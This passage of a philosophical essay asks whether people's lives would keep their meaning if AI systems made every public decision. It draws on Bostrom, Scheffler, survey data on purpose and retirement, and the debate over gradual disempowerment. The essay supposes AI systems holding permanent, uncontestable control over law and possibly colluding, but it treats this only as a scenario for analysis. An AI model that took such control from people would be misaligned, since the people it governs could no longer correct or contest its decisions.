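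Bostrom is fairly hopeful even about deep redundancy. He thinks life could be full of pleasure and beauty, and AI could set people engaging challenges, which he calls "artificial purpose". He also considers the objection, based on Metz's general theory of meaning, that a meaningful life has to produce something good, which people whose efforts were redundant couldn't do. Bostrom replies that it may be enough to love and appreciate good things. Hammerton objects that Bostrom doesn't defend this reply against rival theories or explain how much pleasure would make up for a given lack of meaning. But if Bostrom is right, sidelined people could lead meaningful lives by appreciating good laws they had no part in making, and the flourishing condition would be easier to meet.

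Personal ties are Bostrom's most convincing source of purpose. The Independent reports that he calls one of his defences against futility "sociocultural entanglement" and gives the example of making a present by hand for somebody you care about. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), he imagined a robot replacing a parent without anyone noticing. He thought something might still be lost, because part of the value lies in continuing the relationship between that particular parent and child.

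In the same interview he said people may want human beings to do certain jobs, including those of priests and politicians. Sidelined people could certainly have human politicians in this sense. They could elect a kind and eloquent woman who visited schools and comforted the bereaved, and they might love her as people love a good priest, but she couldn't change a law for them.

Scott Alexander's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* points out that Bostrom barely discusses politics, which many philosophers have considered the highest human activity. Alexander also doubts that sport would survive. If a computer could calculate from your genes exactly how much you could lift after two years of perfect training, there would be little reason to hold a lifting contest. Wallace writes in a note that most meaningful activities depend on the limits of human biology and might lose their value if people altered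 those limits too much. Arena Magazine goes further and calls it a fantasy that people in a solved world would keep their present biology and desires. If the judge's descendants used their private freedom to remake themselves, she might no longer feel at home even at the dinner table.

Some goods stay scarce however advanced technology becomes. Schwitzgebel, in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), gives the example of first place in a contest, which not everyone who wants it can have. The final say over a law is similarly scarce. People could share it by voting, but not while AI systems hold it, no matter how wealthy people become. Most of Bostrom's remedies are for people whom nobody needs, and they would work about as well whether or not those people governed themselves.

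One remedy, ritual, connects later people with those alive now. It is the best option Alexander finds in the book for readers who want to make a real difference without contrivance, and he suggests a secular version. Perhaps your hard-working grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her. No machine can remember her for you, so even in a world without problems you would have something that only you can do.

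The judge could leave such a request by asking her family to read one of her rulings aloud each year on her birthday and argue about whether she got it right. Her great-granddaughter could grant it, and AI systems could not do so in the family's place. If the judge asked instead that human judges correct her mistakes, only later people could grant that request too, but in this future they would be unable to.

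## The objection that most people have never shaped history

Few people leave behind anything that a court could correct. A bus driver with two daughters has never decided anything about the law, so he might wonder what the judge's troubles have to do with him. If AI systems replace ministers and bankers he has never met, he may not see why his life should mean any less.

The economist Tyler Cowen asked, "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a comment on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. He pointed out that one person has almost no bargaining power against a society united against him, with or without AI.

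The objection gets stronger when we look at the driver's life in detail. If he gave up his job, somebody much like him would take it. He buys too little to affect prices. He may lose his house in a recession whose causes even the officials who are supposed to manage the economy don't fully understand. He can vote, but his party always wins where he lives, and in office it often drops the policies he voted for. Engineers he will never meet decide what his phone shows him. Nobody asked him whether he wanted the internet. He has some influence over what his daughters believe, but will have less over his grandchildren.

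Powerful people are often helpless outside their own field. A prime minister who can change a tax can't stop a fashion, and a technology billionaire can't prevent a recession. Humanity has also never had a reliable way of passing on its values, which have changed enormously over the past thousand years.

Yet the driver is reasonably happy and finds plenty of meaning in his family, friends and work. So the meaning in his life can't depend on shaping history. If other people already make nearly every large decision for him, it should matter little to him if machines make them instead, and he might gain if the machines governed better.

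Europe's aristocrats are a common example. They lost most of their power as industry grew, but their descendants are still richer than average and have antibiotics and central heating. Most people would rather be one of those descendants than a duke in 1750, who had far more power but could easily die of smallpox.

The duke might prefer that life for his great-grandchildren too. But suppose he has spent forty years strengthening his family's control of a county so that his heirs can govern it, and then learns that they will be healthy and have a charming house, but no more say than their neighbours. He could be delighted for them and still conclude that his project had failed. Other people needn't be sorry, since the neighbours gained what his family lost. But the example shows that, as the judge fears, heirs can live better while the project they were meant to inherit loses its point.

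### How much of a life is safe

In his Boston Review essay, Johnston used self-standing goods to argue that even extinction need not make life pointless. These goods help the driver more, because in his case humanity survives. Johnston thought joy was a *proper* response to company and music, not just a pleasant one, and that it would be no less proper if things went badly later.

He also valued trying to be thankful, perhaps to nobody in particular, for what humanity has already received. There might have been no consciousness at all, and other people could easily have been much worse than they are. He thought even the last people on earth might feel such gratitude, as some people do when they are dying. The judge could be grateful in this way for centuries of self-government, which happened regardless of what comes next. That might console her, but self-government would still be lost.

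Scheffler named fewer exceptions, chiefly relief from severe pain and friendship. He worried that friends would lose their outside interests, but this worry is weaker here because most of those interests would survive if AI made the decisions. Two men who met at football could still talk about football, though two lawyers who became friends by arguing about cases might have less to say to each other. Scheffler also thought that people facing doomsday would be less willing to have children, and so would miss everything that comes with raising them. The driver's daughters and their descendants would not have that reason to avoid having children.

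One of Scheffler's exceptions is less helpful to the objection. He thought the existence of later people would still matter to us even if we knew there would be none. Similarly, people could still care about self-government after it had ended for good. The judge's great-granddaughter might enjoy her friends and her garden and still care about the law.

A rough count suggests how much of an ordinary life these goods cover. Suppose the driver is awake for 112 hours a week. He spends 47 of them on family, friends, football and television, which are almost all self-standing goods. He drives for 38 hours and spends 24 on housework, shopping and getting to work. The driving and housework mostly help people who need to travel or eat that week. He spends the remaining three hours on his union branch, which is campaigning for a law on rest breaks that later drivers could defend and improve. Only the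 union work, less than 3 per cent of his waking time, clearly needs later people to have a say.

But hours are a poor measure of importance, and he may consider those three the most worthwhile of his week. If he fled a dictatorship and drives the bus so that his daughters can grow up as citizens who choose their government, then part of the point of his 38 hours of driving also depends on people having influence later. Johnston himself accepted that many long-term plans and commitments presuppose a human future. So most people could expect to keep most of what makes their lives worth living, but some would lose the purpose around which they had organised the rest.

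### People with little say or no job

If people needed a say in public affairs to find life meaningful, people with less say should report less meaning. The Global Flourishing Study asked 202,898 people in 22 countries how far they agreed, on a scale from 0 to 10, with the statement "I understand my purpose in life". The averages in *Analytic methodology for demographic variation analyses for wave 1* include 8.87 in Indonesia, 7.96 in Egypt, 6.99 in the United States, 6.65 in Sweden and 5.67 in Japan.

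Egyptians have far less say over their government than Swedes do, so these figures are evidence against the view that meaning depends on political power. The evidence is weak because, according to the paper, translation, habits of answering and the season of the interviews may all affect comparisons between countries. It would be better to compare people within the same country. The study's participants also answered questions about political voice, and *Demographic Variation in Political Voice Across 22 Countries* uses their answers to compare groups such as the young and the old. Researchers could use the same data to see whether people who feel they have no voice are less sure of their purpose than others in their own country.

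The survey is more useful on work. Retired people (7.80) and homemakers (7.68) averaged about the same as employees (7.67), while students averaged 7.32 and unemployed people looking for a job averaged 7.08. Age may explain the retired people's score, since people in their sixties and seventies averaged about 7.8 overall. Averages varied more with religious attendance than with work status, from 7.19 among people who never attended services to 8.49 among those who went more than once a week. People who had no say in AI's decisions could still join a congregation.

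*Well-being balance and lived experiences*, another survey, found a similar order for well-being in general, with retired people and homemakers at the top and unemployed job-seekers at the bottom. But homemakers are needed at home, and both groups at the top scored higher than employed people on providing for and nurturing others. These results suggest that people can do without a job, which is a weaker claim than that they can do without being needed.

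Studies of retirement seem at first to disagree. In *What Is the Purpose in Retiring?*, Best and Hill (2020) surveyed 558 people in Hawaii with an average age of 60. Those who had fully retired reported a lower sense of purpose than those working or partly retired. But some people retire because they are ill or have lost their jobs, and those troubles could themselves lower their sense of purpose.

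*The Effects of Retirement on Sense of Purpose in Life* avoids this problem by using American pension rules. Americans can first claim a reduced state pension at 62 and a full one between 65 and 67, depending on when they were born, and many retire at those ages. Because reaching pension age doesn't depend on health or mood, the researchers could use it to separate the effect of retiring from the troubles that lead some people to retire. They followed 8,113 people between 2006 and 2016 and measured purpose with seven questions.

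In a simple comparison, retired people scored 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread) lower on sense of purpose than people at work. When the researchers followed the same people over time, the gap shrank to 0.08. When they used the pension ages, retirement raised sense of purpose by about 0.32 standard deviations, though this estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 0.07 to 0.57. The gain was clear in the first four years, but between four and eight years the researchers could not distinguish it from zero.

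It also applies mainly to people who retired because they had reached a pension age. People who retired because of the rule at 62 were 44 per cent less likely than the whole sample to have been very satisfied with their jobs. Leaving a dull job can evidently help people find a purpose, so retirement may help the driver if he dislikes his route. The finding is less relevant to the judge, who loves her work. If they retired today, both would keep their votes and younger people would run public life, whereas if AI made the decisions, nobody of any age would get a turn at making them.

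Evidence about political activity also favours the driver. In *Volunteering and political participation are differentially associated with eudaimonic and social well-being*, Pavlova and Lühr (2023) used survey answers from 29 European countries in 2012 and 2013. They compared people who volunteered for non-political organisations or took part in politics, for example by signing a petition, with people who didn't. Both activities had only small links with measures such as a sense of direction, mastery and social support, and the links were more favourable for volunteering than for politics. The researchers had suggested beforehand that failed attempts to change policy might leave people feeling less capable and with less sense of purpose. The links did not differ consistently between more and less democratic countries.

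People who stay out of politics can still join in if something alarms them, and having that option may matter to them even if they never use it. The survey can't show how much it matters, because it only compares people who use their influence with people who don't, and everyone in it lived in a society where at least some humans had influence.

Other research gives the objection less support. PsyPost's *How perceiving your country as democratic boosts mental health* describes researchers' attempt to explain the link between political systems and mental health by a basic need for autonomy, the need to feel that one's actions are voluntary and free from coercion. Earlier research on this need mostly looked at families, schools and workplaces. People sidelined by AI could still feel autonomous at home. Mental health also differs from meaning, and cheerful people may simply view their governments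 more favorably.

The OECD's *Political voice*, which draws on a survey in 38 countries, suggests that people may feel they lack a political voice partly because education and digital media have raised their expectations. If so, later generations who had never expected a say might mind its absence less than people would today. They would be happier, but the judge's project would still need them to have a say, whether or not they wanted one.

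### A hundred-millionth and nothing

The respondents in these surveys may not make large decisions themselves, but they live in a world where other humans do. A defender of the shaping condition can argue that this matters even to people with hardly any influence. If 100 million voters have equal power, each has only a hundred-millionth of it, but together they have all of it. If AI systems made every decision, people would have no power, either individually or together.

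The driver might reply that he can't do anything with a hundred-millionth. His vote decides an election only if everyone else's votes are tied. Suppose there are two parties, and he thinks all results between 45 and 55 per cent for his own are equally likely. The chance of an exact tie among 100 million other voters is then about 1 in 10 million, so he will almost certainly never cast the deciding vote.

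Even so, his vote may be worth casting. If the better party's policies would be worth £100 to each of 100 million people, the result is worth £10 billion. A one-in-ten-million chance of deciding it is then worth £1,000, which is enough to justify a walk to the polling station. These numbers are invented, and the chance is far smaller where one party always wins. But by the same calculation, a vote with no influence at all would be worth nothing, however much was at stake.

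Voters together don't hold *all* the power either. Even a large majority can't reliably get a particular company to switch off a particular data centre, because the law protects the company and money buys influence. But voters who cared enough for long enough could elect people to change the law, and eventually the constitution. This would be slow and might fail. If AI systems made every decision, though, people couldn't change the law even if they all agreed.

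For the driver, this is mainly a loss of justice. An equal vote, however small, is a recognition that his consent counts, and he can lose that recognition and still find as much meaning in his daughters and his football.

The judge's loss is different, and the objection doesn't apply to it. The objection is about how much influence each person has, whereas the shaping condition requires only that some later people can shape a project. A few courts answerable to an electorate would be enough for the judge. Someone with almost no power can still have a project that needs other people to have some. The driver who fled a dictatorship, for example, depends on influence that he may never use himself.

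### People like us

Another reply is that people share in decisions made by others like them. When the driver's team wins, he says "we" won, although he only watched the match. Perhaps he also feels that "we" abolished hanging or built the health service, and he couldn't say this of anything the AI systems did.

This is true of some people, but human rulers don't guarantee it. Probably few Indians in 1900 thought of the British viceroy's decisions as their own. The driver may feel no closer to a central banker than to a machine, especially if the machine answers his letters. People might even take pride in AI systems that learned from human writing, as a town takes pride in someone who grew up there and became famous after moving away.

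Human government does offer people something more definite, the chance that they or their children could join it. John Major, the son of a music-hall performer, left school at sixteen and became prime minister of Britain. The driver's daughters could become judges. If he has given up holidays to pay for their education so that they might, his sacrifice would lose part of its point if AI made those decisions instead. If he only likes feeling that people like him are in charge, he would lose a sense of belonging. That is a real loss, but it doesn't make his work less worth doing.

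### Objecting to a decision

People can contest and reverse what other people decide. In practice the powerless have often found this almost impossible, but their rulers could rarely ignore them completely. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". Kulveit and colleagues make the same point about states that depend on their citizens. Duvenaud adds that democracy spread through competition between countries, not moral progress.

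Duvenaud's argument and much of Cowen's answer to it are about security. Cowen thinks individuals are safe today because the powerful rarely combine to exploit them, and he sees no good reason to expect AI systems to combine either. He suggests that Chinese and American systems are unlikely to collude much with each other. He also expects people to own many of the systems, which would leave them with some influence. But if people owned nothing that could affect a decision, rivalry between AI systems might keep them safe without giving them any say.

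The driver's greatest fear should be losing the ability to object if a system treats him unfairly, for instance by taking away his licence by mistake. No human could then correct the mistake. He would lose security and justice even if such mistakes were rare. The judge would lose these too, but her work would also lose some of its meaning, because she wrote her rulings for courts that could hear an objection and admit that she had been wrong.

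### Hoping for descendants

Powerless people in the past could at least hope that their descendants would have a say. The American campaigner Susan B. Anthony, who was arrested in 1872 for voting illegally as a woman, worked for women's suffrage for more than fifty years. She died in 1906, fourteen years before a constitutional amendment secured it. Her work still had a point because other women might one day be able to vote. If she had known that nobody would ever again have a vote that counted, the work would have lost most of its meaning, even if later generations of women were going to live in comfort.

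Few powerless people have had hopes like hers. An English serf in 1250 probably expected his grandchildren to be serfs, and if he hoped for something better, it was likely to be in heaven. He still married, sang, buried his parents and got the harvest in. His life had meaning even though he had no political future to look forward to. People with no say in AI's decisions could have all this too, and eat better than he did.

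The serf was wrong about the future. Serfdom in England had largely disappeared by about 1500, and his descendants eventually got the vote. On Scheffler's view, the value of what people do can depend on what happens later, whether or not they expect it. So the serf may have unknowingly belonged to a history that led towards freedom, which nobody could do if AI systems kept control for good. But this hardly changes the worth of his harvest, which fed his family that winter either way. The driver is like the serf in most of what he does, and like Anthony in the three hours a week he spends at his union branch.
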